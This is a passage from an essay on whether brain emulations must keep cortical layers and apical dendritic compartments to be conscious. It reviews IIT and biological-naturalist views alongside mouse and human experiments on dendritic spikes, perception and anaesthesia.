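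Layers matter in a real brain because they help keep the compartments apart. In rat visual cortex, apical input can amplify only if the trunk is at least about half a millimetre long, which requires cortex of a certain thickness. Layer 1 also brings together the feedback fibres, the tufts and the axons of many SOM cells. In a program, none of this has to depend on depth. The programmer can set the coupling strength between the two compartments directly, so the simulated trunk needs no length, and can connect each simulated SOM cell to the correct compartment by name. The section on simplified simulations covers whether a formula could replace the compartments themselves. Marvan and colleagues look ahead to conscious information processing in silicon, so they do not tie the view to living tissue either.

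Using layers as a stand-in for dendritic compartments could cause mistakes, since V2's side branches in layer 5 of V1 may contact basal dendrites. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm consider the possibility that fibres from the higher-order thalamus amplify a cell's message if they end in layer 1 and become part of it if they end lower down. If V2's feedback worked in the same way, some of it would add to the message in the original brain rather than amplify it. An emulator who followed the theory and sent all the feedback to the apical tufts would then change how the person saw.

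## The view that the physical wiring itself must be kept

On this view, an emulation can be conscious only if physical connections like the brain's carry its signals. Even if an emulation delivered every feedback signal to the right compartment of the right simulated cell, and each cell burst when the original would have, someone could still object that the computer contains no dendrites and no layer 1, only numbers that stand for them. A more cautious person might claim only that nobody knows which details matter, so it is prudent to copy the wiring for now. This position is compatible with thinking that software could well be conscious, and it needs a different defence.

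### What artificial systems lack

In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, the dendritic theorists Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) argue that large language models are not conscious. They argue first that these models receive strings of text, which provide little of an animal's rich sensory contact with its surroundings and have no link to any needs of the system's own. They also argue that the models have no counterpart of the thalamus, the arousal systems or pyramidal cells with two compartments. Finally, they suggest that consciousness may depend on how living things are organised, from molecules up to the whole body.

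Only the last argument is a serious problem for a brain emulation. Its makers could include a thalamus and two-compartment cells, and connect it to a camera or a virtual body. A good copy should also have the person's motives. But most models leave out what happens inside neurons. Aru and colleagues give the example of the Krebs cycle, a series of chemical reactions by which cells extract energy from food. A program that describes these reactions can't supply a cell with energy, because that takes real molecules. They suggest that consciousness may be just as impossible to separate from its machinery, though they don't think it requires the Krebs cycle in particular.

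They also say they are not claiming that software could never capture consciousness, so their argument establishes little more than a possibility. Metabolism might be necessary only because it keeps neurons alive and firing, as the heart does, without contributing anything else to experience. They do not think wiring is enough either, since the connections between thalamus and cortex stay the same in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, when consciousness disappears.

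### Biological computation

Aru and Borjan Milinkovic have since developed biological computationalism. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic (2026) presents it as an alternative to both computational functionalism and the view that only biological systems can be conscious. Aru and Milinkovic accept that brains compute but think they do so differently from digital computers in three respects.

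Brain computation is hybrid, mixing discrete events with continuous change. For example, a spike from V2 is a discrete event, but it shifts the voltage of a V1 cell's tuft continuously, and that voltage may set off a calcium spike. Brain computation is also "scale-inseparable" because ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity all affect one another, which leaves no clear boundary between the algorithm and the tissue that runs it. Finally, it is metabolically grounded, because a limited energy supply shapes what the brain can represent and how it learns. Milinkovic concludes that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate".

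Someone who builds emulations might reply that a computer can approximate continuous change as closely as anyone likes. Suppose a voltage of 10 millivolts in the tuft decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. After 10 milliseconds, the true value is 3.68 millivolts. A simple program that updates the voltage every millisecond gets 3.49, and one that updates it every tenth of a millisecond gets 3.66. As the steps get shorter, the error soon becomes smaller than the cell's own noise.

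Milinkovic's main concern, however, is how the computation happens rather than how accurate it is. He thinks that a brain computes by unfolding in physical time, whereas a computer only approximates the result through a digital procedure. The difference is real, but it is unclear why it should matter for experience. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) relays the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why we should believe this about consciousness when it isn't true of other things the body does, such as motor control. Neurons in the spinal cord are also hybrid, tightly coupled across scales and short of energy, so these three properties cannot by themselves explain why only some neural activity is conscious.

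### Seth on living systems

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, by which he means that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

Part of his case is against computational functionalism. A standard digital computation depends only on the order of its steps, not how long they take, but brains may also depend on precise timing, electric fields and chemicals that diffuse between cells. One of these chemicals, nitric oxide, passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Some spikes that carry signals also seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

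Seth counts Lamme's theory among those that emphasise, or can be framed as emphasising, the brain's dynamics rather than its computations. On that reading, algorithmic recurrence may not be enough. Running an emulation at a tenth of normal speed, which is harmless on the permissive view, might also remove something needed for consciousness, because events would keep their order but not their physical timing. But Seth notes that such theories generally leave open whether the same dynamics in another material would produce consciousness.

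Seth also distinguishes simulating a process from realising it. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. The objection that it would feel wet to a simulated person assumes, as he points out, that a simulated person can feel anything. But the comparison does not show that a simulated brain would lack consciousness, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them. We would first need to know whether consciousness is like rain or addition in this respect.

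Seth's positive case begins with the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body and help regulate it, for instance by keeping blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experience is mostly about objects and space. The need for regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts. Seth links the brain's regulation of the body to this cellular upkeep through the free energy principle, a mathematical account in which systems maintain themselves by keeping something like prediction error low.

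This gives Seth an answer to Lau's question, because he uses facts about life to help explain what experience is like. His case that experience requires life is weaker. An emulation with a simulated body would also have to regulate its simulated blood pressure, and the origin of emotions in regulation does not show that they require a real metabolism. Seth accepts that his case may be entirely wrong and that researchers still dispute the free energy principle. He also does not think that life has to be based on carbon.

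### Block on roles and realizers

The philosopher Ned Block explained a different version in a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Block distinguishes a role, the abstract pattern of what causes what, from its realizer, whatever fills that role. Relays and gears can both fill the role of adding. In a V1 cell, the role might be to respond more strongly when feedback accompanies input from the eyes, and the realizer would include the calcium channels of the apical trunk. Computational functionalists think the role is enough for consciousness, but Block suspects that consciousness may also require a particular kind of realizer.

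Block does not think the material matters in itself. Neurons might work with different ions, or perhaps even in silicon, as long as the mechanisms were similar. To show why mechanisms could matter, he contrasts freezing with reasoning. A machine can simulate freezing without anything turning solid, whereas a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block says nobody knows which of the two consciousness resembles. He considers a biological requirement as plausible as the alternative, but does not claim to have strong evidence for it.

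It is hard to say where roles end and realizers begin. A calcium channel has a role too, since it opens at certain voltages and lets calcium in, and a modeller can add that role to the program. Block's 2025 paper, as summarized in SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, answers that anyone who keeps moving to lower levels will eventually reach something that is not computational. That preserves the distinction, but it does not tell an engineer which realizers to copy, and the lowest level may lie far below dendrites and synapses. A keynote abstract from ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference, questions the choice between roles and realizers on the grounds that the two are inextricably related in living, conscious beings.

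### Integrated information theory and the ordinary computer

The clearest case for keeping the physical wiring comes from Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). As Seth describes it, an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure in a physical system where integrated information reaches a maximum. Roughly, information is integrated to the extent that the system's parts constrain one another in ways that would be lost if the system were cut in two. Under IIT, a purely feedforward network has no consciousness, while a network with the right kind of physical loops has some, whatever it is made of.

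Two electronic units, A and B, could be connected by a wire in each direction, so that each copies the other's last state. If someone flips A, B flips at the next tick because of the wire between them. A program could instead keep the states of A and B in two memory locations and swap them at every tick. The sequence of states would be the same, but the two memory locations would not act on each other directly. A processor would read both values and write them back, and a minute later the same processor, with the same wires, might be calculating a payroll. IIT applies to how the computer's physical circuits affect one another, and those circuits do not include a loop between A and B.

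A faithful laminar model has the same problem on a larger scale. Putting every simulated feedback synapse in the correct layer and on the correct branch would change only what the computer stores and calculates, not how its circuits are connected. Aru and colleagues write that software lacks the "real cause-effect power" that IIT requires for integrating information. The computer's circuits might have a small cause-effect structure of their own, but it would differ from the brain's.

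IIT is highly controversial, and the unfolding argument applies to it directly. Even if IIT is correct, cortical depth has no special status in it. A flat circuit whose parts affected one another exactly as the brain's parts do should have the same cause-effect structure as the brain.

### Whether anyone requires layers

Aru and colleagues, Milinkovic, Seth and Block do not treat laminar targeting as a condition for consciousness in their arguments. Aru and colleagues come closest, because they give a central role to layer 5 pyramidal cells. But they identify these cells by the position of their cell bodies, and they require only that the input reach the right compartment of the cell. They also say that the mammalian brain may not be the only architecture capable of consciousness.

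The claim that an emulation must physically keep its layers is therefore an inference from these views. The argument is roughly that consciousness depends on the brain's physical organisation, which includes laminar targeting, so an emulation must keep that targeting. But that organisation also includes blood vessels, the position of every mitochondrion and the exact length of every axon. Without a further reason to single out layers, the argument equally supports keeping all of these.

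Seth describes an experiment that suggests why the physical wiring might matter. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. The cortex may have evolved to use its geometry in a similar way, for instance through electric fields around the long, parallel apical dendrites. Depth would then matter through its effects on the cells, which an engineer could measure and add to a program. The example therefore supports a more detailed model, but not necessarily a physical one.

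### Layers in software

A bigger difficulty for the necessity claim is that it gives no reason to include cortical layers in a program. Two emulations could run on the same computer, one representing all six layers and the other none. If consciousness requires physical wiring like the brain's, neither is conscious, because a simulated layer is only a data structure. If software can be conscious, the layers matter only to the extent that they change the processing.

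Supporters of IIT and the biological views cannot use them to recommend software with layers over software without layers, though this is no objection to the views as theories of consciousness. Under IIT, a more detailed program comes no closer to being conscious, since the extra detail leaves the computer's circuits connected as before. Seth allows for an intermediate possibility, in which consciousness depends on a biological form of computation that a digital computer can only approximate. He considers it an open question whether the approximation would be good enough. If it could be, and if fields or delays in the cortex depend on depth, including depth in the software might help.

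Someone who thinks causal organisation matters can still accept a software emulation. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, a blog essay, describes the view that a robot would have a mind like ours if its internal mechanisms were sufficiently like ours "at an abstract causal level", whatever its material. The mechanisms of a giant lookup table that gave all the right answers would probably be too different. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate a similar contrast with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

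On this view, the emulation must respond to interference as the original brain would. If an experimenter lowers the number that represents a V1 cell's apical voltage, the emulated cell should stop bursting but keep firing single spikes. A point neuron could reproduce the cell's normal output perfectly and still have no such number to lower. This is a good reason to keep compartments, though not depth as such, and it does not require real dendrites.

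To hold this view, this person has to reject IIT's account of which causes count. They can point out that the stored voltage does affect the cell's next state, through physical events in the processor. A defender of IIT will answer that those events belong to the processor and would follow the same wires whatever the program simulated. Measuring the emulation's behaviour could not settle which of them is right.

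Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, takes almost the opposite position to IIT. He proposes training models on recordings of neural activity and behaviour, without reconstructing the circuits, and conjectures that conscious states depend on which activity occurs, not on what caused it. As evidence he cites brain surgery on awake patients, in which electrical stimulation can produce emotions, images and even a desire to act. But these patients' wiring is intact, and Mitelut thinks the current very likely engages specific circuits. The surgery therefore shows that an artificial cause can start a conscious state, but not that the rest of the causal path is dispensable.

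### What different hardware would change

Neuromorphic chips are electronic circuits that work more like nervous systems than ordinary chips do. Some communicate in spikes, and others use continuously varying currents and voltages. If an engineer gave each simulated V1 and V2 cell its own circuit and joined them with physical connections in both directions, the feedback loop would physically exist. Under IIT, this could give the emulation a cause-effect structure close to the brain's. A chip on which one shared circuit updated thousands of cells in turn would have much the same problem as an ordinary computer, even if it exchanged spikes.

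Block would judge the machine by whether its circuits' mechanisms were similar enough to those of neurons. For Milinkovic, new wiring alone would probably not be enough, because the machine's energy use would also have to shape its computation across many scales. Seth's preferred version of biological naturalism would require the machine to be alive in some relevant sense, and a chip that never produces or repairs its own parts is not alive in that sense.

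Even such a chip could lack the cortical layers. The engineer could place each cell's apical and somatic circuits side by side on a flat surface and run V2's feedback to the apical one. The connections would be physical and the compartments separate, but nothing on the chip would correspond to layer 1.

### Copying detail while nobody knows what matters

The prudential argument does not depend on any of these theories. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether an emulation needs only neurons and their connections or must go down to individual molecules. They also report that the importance of many features is poorly understood, including gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). After the scan, researchers cannot go back for a measurement they left out, because they have to record activity while the animal is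 alive and then cut its brain into slices tens of nanometres thick to map the synapses.

Kent (2019) uses an analogy in *Replication Ethics* to discuss personal identity, and it also applies here. Before anyone knew about DNA, it might have seemed that there was no fact about who a child's father was beyond who acted as the father and was accepted as such. Genetics then revealed a fact that many people now care about. A theory of consciousness might similarly give importance to some feature of the brain that looks irrelevant today, and an emulator who had kept a record of that feature could still use it.

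Recording the depth of each synapse would take very little storage, and a scan that locates each synapse already contains the information. A human brain has about 10^15 synapses, so at two bytes each, their depths would take up 2 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the data for even a small mammalian brain at up to an exabyte, which is 500 times as much. Molecular detail is much more likely to be lost, because standard electron microscopy reveals little about receptors or ion channels. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses, can preserve some of this detail. Someone building an emulation on a limited budget should probably spend it on capturing molecular detail before worrying about layers.

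Storing a detail takes far fewer resources than including it in every run, so it can be prudent to store details that the running model leaves out. Someone could also use the stored record to build a physical version later if software turned out not to be enough. To decide what the running model needs, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect structural, functional and molecular data from each individual animal, using worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, and find out which details a faithful emulation of these animals requires. This strategy is sensible, but none of these animals has a six-layered cortex, so researchers would learn little about laminar feedback from the results.

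In mammals, researchers could test whether including synaptic depth improves their predictions. Seth describes measures of informational closure, which show whether knowing a system's finer details improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. If a model of V1 and V2 predicted activity equally well with and without synaptic depth, and also predicted the effects of stimulating or silencing cells, it would be reasonable to leave depth out of the program.

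Such tests measure activity and behaviour but not experience. As Kent points out, even an emulation with every functionally relevant feature of a brain would not necessarily be conscious unless functionalism is true. This uncertainty applies to every omitted detail, from synaptic depth to the chemistry of mitochondria, so it cannot justify a special effort for layers. It is still a reason to keep the records that are easy to keep, and to include in the running model any details with a specific proposed link to consciousness, such as the separate apical compartment.

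## Whether apical dendrites decide what is perceived

There is better evidence for keeping the apical compartment in an emulation than for keeping cortical depth, though nearly all of it comes from mice. Exciting the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in touch cortex makes mice more likely to respond to a faint touch, and blocking them makes a response less likely. The dendrites therefore affect behaviour that normally depends on perception. It is less clear whether they affect experience, or whether the same input would work as well if it entered the cell elsewhere.

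### Detecting a faint touch

In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had learned to lick when a whisker moved. They varied the movements from too weak to notice to obvious, and used how often the mice responded at each strength to find their detection threshold. During the task, they used a fast-scanning microscope to measure calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in the primary somatosensory cortex, the first cortical area to process touch.

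In some of these cells, dendritic calcium rose with the strength of the whisker movement along much the same curve as the animals' responses. Near the threshold, a mouse sometimes detects a movement and sometimes misses an identical one, and according to *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, the dendritic signals predicted which would happen. The team also recorded spikes at the cell bodies, in this study or its 2020 sequel. Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* that bursts triggered by the dendrites distinguished trials on which mice licked from trials on which they did not, even when the licks were false alarms and the whisker had not moved.

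This activity could be a by-product of the decision to lick, so the experimenters altered it directly. When they excited the apical dendrites with light, the mice responded to weaker movements and also gave more false alarms. When they suppressed dendritic activity with a drug, the mice needed stronger movements to respond.

*Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* suggests that the false alarms occurred because the mice felt a touch that was not there, an interpretation it calls "bold but highly plausible". But the mice might instead have become more willing to lick on weak evidence. Signal detection theory measures how well an animal tells touch from no touch as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If, to use invented rates, the light raised hits from 60 to 75 per cent and false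 alarms from 10 to 20 per cent, d′ would be 1.53 before and 1.52 after, so the mouse would be no better at telling the two apart. Either a phantom touch that added the same amount of activity to every trial or a lower standard for licking could produce this result.

The experiment is also consistent with the permissive view, as a simulation by Whyte and colleagues helps to show. Their model has 90 layer 5 cells with separate apical and somatic compartments, 90 inhibitory cells, and 10 thalamic cells. It "detects" a touch when the number of spikes in the following second exceeds a fixed criterion. Exciting the simulated dendrites made the cells burst more and lowered the detection threshold, while inhibiting them raised it, as in the mice. But the detector only counts spikes, so enough extra current at the cell bodies should lower the threshold too. Experimenters would have to stimulate the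 cell bodies in real mice, add the same number of spikes, and get a different result to show that it matters where the current enters the cell.

The same model, with identical parameters, also reproduces binocular rivalry. Two groups of cells, each responding to a different picture, compete until one forms a loop with the thalamus, starts bursting and silences the other. A slowly growing current then reduces the winning group's activity, and the percept switches. This shows that the mechanism could work in vision as well as touch. However, it does not favour a dendritic explanation over others, because the model's predictions about what people see agree with those of earlier, less detailed models.

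### Output to the thalamus and midbrain

Layer 5 contains two main classes of pyramidal cell. Corticocortical cells send their axons to other cortical areas and to the striatum, a structure below the cortex involved in choosing actions. Descending cells send theirs to the thalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and some also reach the striatum. In *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020) used mouse lines to study each class separately and found that detection depended "almost exclusively" on apical activity in the descending cells.

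Moberg and Takahashi (2022), in *Neocortical layer 5 subclasses*, report that suppressing these cells' output in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that combines information from several senses, raised the detection threshold. Cells that project to PoM, a higher-order part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with touch cortex, also affected the threshold. Output to the pons, a relay to the cerebellum, was unnecessary for detection, and output to the striatum had little or no role.

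These results do not fit easily with a theory about loops between cortical areas. The feedback to the descending cells' tufts may well come from other areas, but the resulting bursts leave the cortex. Moberg and Takahashi add that descending cells do not connect to nearby corticocortical cells, so a burst cannot directly change what those cells send to higher areas. It can do so indirectly, through a loop from cortex to thalamus and back, because PoM sends signals back to touch cortex, mainly to corticocortical cells.

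Dendritic integration theory already includes a loop through the thalamus. Defenders of recurrent processing theory (RPT), as Lamme usually states it, would have to either count the thalamic route as part of the recurrence or deny that this experiment concerned the recurrence that makes perception conscious. If human vision has the same arrangement, an emulation that reproduced every connection between V1 and V2 but left out the pulvinar would still break an important loop.

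### What a lick measures

The prominence of the superior colliculus also raises the possibility that the dendrites influence the decision to act, not the feeling of touch. In a touch task described in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, about two-thirds of descending cells fired more before licks towards the opposite side, while corticocortical cells showed no such preference. When mice learned to blink at a visual cue, the activity of descending cells in V1 reflected the behaviour only after training, and inhibiting these cells reduced the blink responses.

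Training may affect the dendrites. *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites* describes mice that learned to release a lever for water when their whiskers met a pole. Calcium events spread through whole tufts during this task, and learning from reward recruited this activity. In *Perirhinal input to neocortical layer 1 controls learning*, Doron, Shin and colleagues (2020) found that fibres from the perirhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, control associative learning through their input to layer 1 of sensory cortex. A calcium spike in a trained mouse might therefore partly reflect the learned connection between a touch and a reward.

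The dendrites probably do more than send a motor command. The pons matters for reflexive responses such as the trained blink, but mice could detect touches without the descending cells' output to it. But detecting a stimulus does not require experiencing it. People with damage to V1 can sometimes point to objects that they say they cannot see, and a mouse cannot tell us whether it felt the touch it detected. Lamme's reluctance to rely on reports also applies to mice that fail to lick, since they might still have felt the touch.

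Confidence would be a better measure. Rodents usually wait longer for a delayed reward when they are sure of their choice, so experimenters can record how long they wait before giving up. If mice waited as long after false alarms caused by the light as after real touches, it would be more plausible that the light made them feel a touch than that it lowered their standard for licking. But an unconscious system could also track how reliable its own signals are, so this result wouldn't prove that the mice consciously felt anything.

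The bigger limitation for RPT is that detecting a single touch doesn't require grouping or separating figure from background, which Lamme attributes to recurrence. Moberg and Takahashi note that the pathway from auditory cortex to the striatum drives choices when mice tell sounds apart, but that the corresponding pathway from sensory cortex matters little for simple detection. Since the circuits that matter depend on the task, we may learn little from touch detection about how a mouse sees a scene.

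Timing is also a problem, because the burst mechanism needs basal and apical input to arrive almost together. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception*, a review by researchers who had recorded responses to touch, notes that in their experiment the top-down signal arrived too long after the sensory one for the two to coincide.

One solution is that the tuft is already excited when the touch arrives. In a 2025 study by Bast and colleagues, as summarized by the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, ongoing input combined with sensory signals through thalamus-dependent coupling. The cells then fired three-spike bursts, so input from before the stimulus can affect even the first responses that leave the cortex. This would preserve a role for apical amplification but not for recurrence, because if the tuft's input precedes the touch, no signal about that touch has yet reached a higher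 area and returned. Marvan and colleagues can accept this more easily than Lamme can, since they treat recurrence as only one way of exciting the tuft.

### Feedback to tufts in mouse visual cortex

The touch experiments manipulated dendrites but did not identify the feedback that normally excites them. Fişek and colleagues (2023) provided some of the missing evidence in *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, using light to activate cells in LM, the higher visual area next to mouse V1, and imaging the effects on V1 cells.

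Feedback from LM cells tended to suppress V1 cells whose receptive fields covered the same part of the scene, and to enhance those whose receptive fields covered a neighbouring part. Images placed just outside a V1 cell's receptive field also produced calcium signals in individual branches of its tuft, which suggest active spikes rather than simple summation. Fişek and colleagues produced similar signals by activating LM cells that contacted those branches.

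This study is much closer to Lamme's theory than a whisker task is, because it concerns feedback between two visual areas and the influence of the surrounding scene. It shows that feedback can engage active dendrites in V1. But the pattern of suppression fits poorly with the simple idea that feedback amplifies a cell's response when the feedback and the cell carry the same information about one place. The pattern may fit grouping better, because a line in one patch of the scene often continues into the next.

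The experiment did not test what the mice perceived. A calcium signal in one branch also does not guarantee that the cell body will fire differently. The amplification view requires the local event to contribute to a larger spike in the apical trunk, or at least to change how the cell responds to its basal input.

### Dendrites and cell bodies that are active together

In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019) found that the tuft and the cell body were nearly always active together in V1. They imaged cell bodies about 530 micrometres below the surface and their apical dendrites about 360 micrometres higher up, in five awake mice that were free to run on a treadmill. If feedback uses the tuft to select which responses become conscious, one might instead expect the tuft and the cell body to be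 active together on some occasions and separately on others.

The cell body was active in 156 of the 157 pairs of cell body and dendrite, and the dendrite was active in all 156. The average correlation between the two signals was 0.54. At each site, more than 80 per cent of calcium events overlapped with an event at the other. The unpaired events were much smaller, so about 97 per cent of the total activity was coupled. Natural films and running both increased activity but did not detectably change the correlation. Francioni and colleagues (2019), who imaged the tuft as well, also found strong coupling in V1, though some activity at the cell body did not reach the tuft. Neither visual stimulation nor running changed the coupling they found.

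These results count against the idea that dendritic spikes are rare and occur only when feedback and sensation coincide. If dendrites are active during nearly all of a cell's strong activity, even when the animal faces a dark screen, a calcium spike alone cannot mark the moment when a stimulus becomes conscious. But the results do not show that apical input is unnecessary. The dendrite and the cell body would also be active together under apical amplification, because a calcium spike produces a burst.

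The recordings also cannot show whether activity began in the dendrite or the cell body. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded voltage and calcium in the same cells in brain slices. Current in the dendrite could trigger a dendritic spike and fast firing at the cell body, but a burst of about 200 spikes per second at the cell body could also trigger a dendritic spike. Both produced bright calcium signals in the dendrite and the cell body. Firing at 50 spikes per second at the cell body did not produce the dendritic calcium signal.

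The calibration also showed that single spikes and slow firing produced almost no calcium signal in layer 5 cell bodies. A cell responding to a line with single spikes while its tuft stayed quiet would therefore have looked inactive, and this is the state that apical input is supposed to convert into bursts. The microscope also took about 65 milliseconds per frame, longer than the window in which the two inputs must coincide. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that the compartments might communicate more flexibly on shorter timescales. Their result is good evidence that bursts and dendritic spikes usually occur together, but much weaker evidence about ordinary spikes.

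Coupling may also vary with the brain area and what the animal is doing. Voigts and Harnett (2020) found that dendrites and cell bodies in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, encoded spatial information differently when mice moved freely in two dimensions. A head-fixed mouse that runs while watching a film may not need its dendrites to carry separate information.

Voltage recordings avoid some of the problems with calcium. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded from the cell body and several apical branches of the same cell at up to 1,000 frames per second, using the smaller pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3 in mouse touch cortex. Below the threshold for spikes, voltages in branches more than 300 micrometres apart had an average correlation of 0.50 in awake mice and 0.73 under anaesthesia. Both figures are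 underestimates because of noise in the recordings. Brief events confined to one branch occurred about three times a minute in awake mice, and none appeared to trigger a spike at the cell body.

Wong-Campos and colleagues conclude that the apical tree of these cells behaves largely as one electrical unit. This suggests that modelling it as a single compartment may be reasonable, and that the branch-specific signals in mouse V1 may matter less for firing. Coupling between the tree and the cell body was looser than within the tree. When a spike travelled from the cell body back up the tree, its size at the cell body had a correlation of only 0.24 with its size in dendrites more than 200 micrometres away. Spikes also travelled further up when firing was speeding up than during sustained fast firing. An emulation with constant coupling between the tree and the cell body would miss this.

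Basal input can also be amplified. Ferrarese, Jouhanneau and colleagues (2018), in *Dendrite-Specific Amplification of Weak Synaptic Input during Network Activity In Vivo*, studied the same class of cell during slow waves of network activity. In the cells' more excited phase, apical inputs had less effect and small basal inputs had more. Neither study contradicts the burst mechanism in large layer 5 cells, but together they show why an emulator should not apply it to every pyramidal cell.

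### Human dendrites

The theory should hold in people as well as mice, because human reports are the basis for connecting neural activity with consciousness. The evidence from human neurons is worrying for the theory. *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018), from the laboratory behind the V1 coupling study, compared layer 5 cells in tissue removed during brain surgery with those of rats. The ends of the human dendrites had much less influence on the cell body, even when they produced their own spikes, and the human cells burst less. Human cortex is thicker, so signals have further to travel, and the human dendrites also had a lower density of ion channels.

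Moberg and Takahashi likewise list this weak influence as an important difference between rodent and human descending cells. The amplification view requires some separation, but a calcium spike that barely changes the cell's output cannot amplify much.

Slice experiments may underestimate the effect. In a living brain, the cells receive chemicals such as noradrenaline, as well as input from the thalamus that seems to help connect the two compartments. Tissue from surgical patients also comes from only a few regions and may not be entirely healthy. A human tuft with many active synapses could have more influence than one that receives current from a single electrode. These limitations are good reasons to repeat the measurements under better conditions, but they don't show that coupling is as strong in humans as in rodents.

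The species difference matters for an emulation even if the theory is wrong, because knowing that a cell has two compartments doesn't tell a modeller how strongly they are coupled. Giving human cells the coupling strength of rat cells would probably make them burst too often.

### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetics let researchers study the loss of consciousness as a whole. In *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2020), Suzuki and Larkum used light to excite the ends of layer 5 apical dendrites in mice. This caused vigorous firing at the cell body in awake mice, but three different anaesthetics blocked the effect. Blocking certain glutamate and acetylcholine receptors with drugs also disconnected the dendrites from the cell body, as did inactivating the higher-order thalamus.

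Impressively, three drugs had the same effect on these cells. The results would explain how anaesthetics could disrupt feedback while leaving much of the brain's feedforward processing intact. V2 might still send signals to the tufts in V1, but the signals would not reach the cell bodies.

However, the permissive view explains this just as well. Feedback is effective only if it can change V1's firing, so both views predict trouble when the tuft disconnects. The vigorous firing in awake mice also complicates the claim that apical input only amplifies. The light may have amplified other input that the cell bodies were probably receiving at the time, but strong apical input may also be able to drive the cells on its own.

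Anaesthetics have many effects besides disconnecting dendrites. Many strengthen inhibition throughout the brain, others block NMDA receptors, and some act on the centres that keep an animal awake. Bharioke and colleagues (2022) found that anaesthesia also makes layer 5 cells fire in synchrony, which could disrupt the signals they carry even if their dendrites stayed connected. Anaesthesia also does not block all signalling between dendrites and the cell body. Wong-Campos and colleagues saw single spikes travel efficiently from the cell body up the dendrites in anaesthetised mice, though this was in a different class of cell and in the opposite direction to signals from the dendrites to the cell body.

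In anaesthetised macaques, electrical stimulation of the central thalamus can restore signs of wakefulness. This fits the theory, since the thalamus helps to couple the compartments, but the stimulation also excites much of the cortex. Experimenters could test the theory better by keeping the dendrites coupled under anaesthesia without otherwise raising activity, and seeing whether signs of perception returned. They would need a measure other than movement, because an unresponsive animal may still be conscious. Some patients who lay still throughout an operation report having dreamed.

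Local decoupling in an awake animal would be more informative than general anaesthesia. Whyte and colleagues describe one such case, in which inhibiting PoM raised the threshold for detecting a touch while the mouse remained awake. In their simulation, inhibiting PoM worked mainly by weakening communication between the compartments, whereas inhibiting the dendrites made calcium spikes less likely. Both interventions reduced bursting and raised the threshold by similar amounts, so a change in behaviour is not enough to tell which of the two has happened.

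### Tests in people

Dykstra, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing circuit-level theories of consciousness in humans* that researchers can now test both apical amplification and dendritic integration theory in people. One approach is to play a sound so faint or well hidden that a person notices it only some of the time, then compare brain activity when they notice it and when they don't. The sound stays the same, so any difference must come from the listener's brain.

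Much of what EEG and its magnetic counterpart, MEG, detect comes from currents flowing along apical dendrites. So researchers can model the cortex, vary the input to different layers, and see which version reproduces the recorded signal. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* did this for a signal that appears when people notice a sound. The model supported a role for layer 5 cells, but the paper states that direct empirical evidence is lacking. It recommends layer-resolved MEG or EEG, fMRI with very strong magnets, and matching electrode recordings in animals.

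Such tests could count against the theory if layer 5 apical activity were the same for heard and unheard sounds. A stronger signal for heard sounds would be harder to interpret. Ordinary synaptic input to the tuft also makes current flow along the dendrite, so the signal could be stronger without calcium spikes. Hearing the sound might also lead to a decision or a report, which might cause the feedback. Experimenters can reduce this second problem by sometimes asking people to ignore the sounds, but they then know less about what the person heard.

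Suzuki and Larkum reported in 2017 that dendritic calcium spikes in rodents can be detected at the surface of the cortex, where surgeons sometimes place electrodes on patients. Fang and colleagues (2025) recorded from the thalamus and frontal cortex of patients who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. During a visual task, they found that activity related to awareness appeared earlier and more strongly in certain higher-order thalamic nuclei. This supports a role for the thalamus but does not show what the dendrites were doing.

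Nobody can yet record the voltage of a tuft and its cell body together while a person says what they perceive, which would be the decisive measurement. To record voltage in the dendrites of living mice, Wong-Campos and colleagues had to add foreign genes to the cells and replace part of the skull with a window. They reached a depth of only 230 micrometres, too shallow for layer 5 cell bodies even in a mouse. A more practical step would be to give human tissue the chemicals and patterned input that its cells normally receive, then measure whether the tuft gains influence.

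### Separating lost feedback from lost coupling

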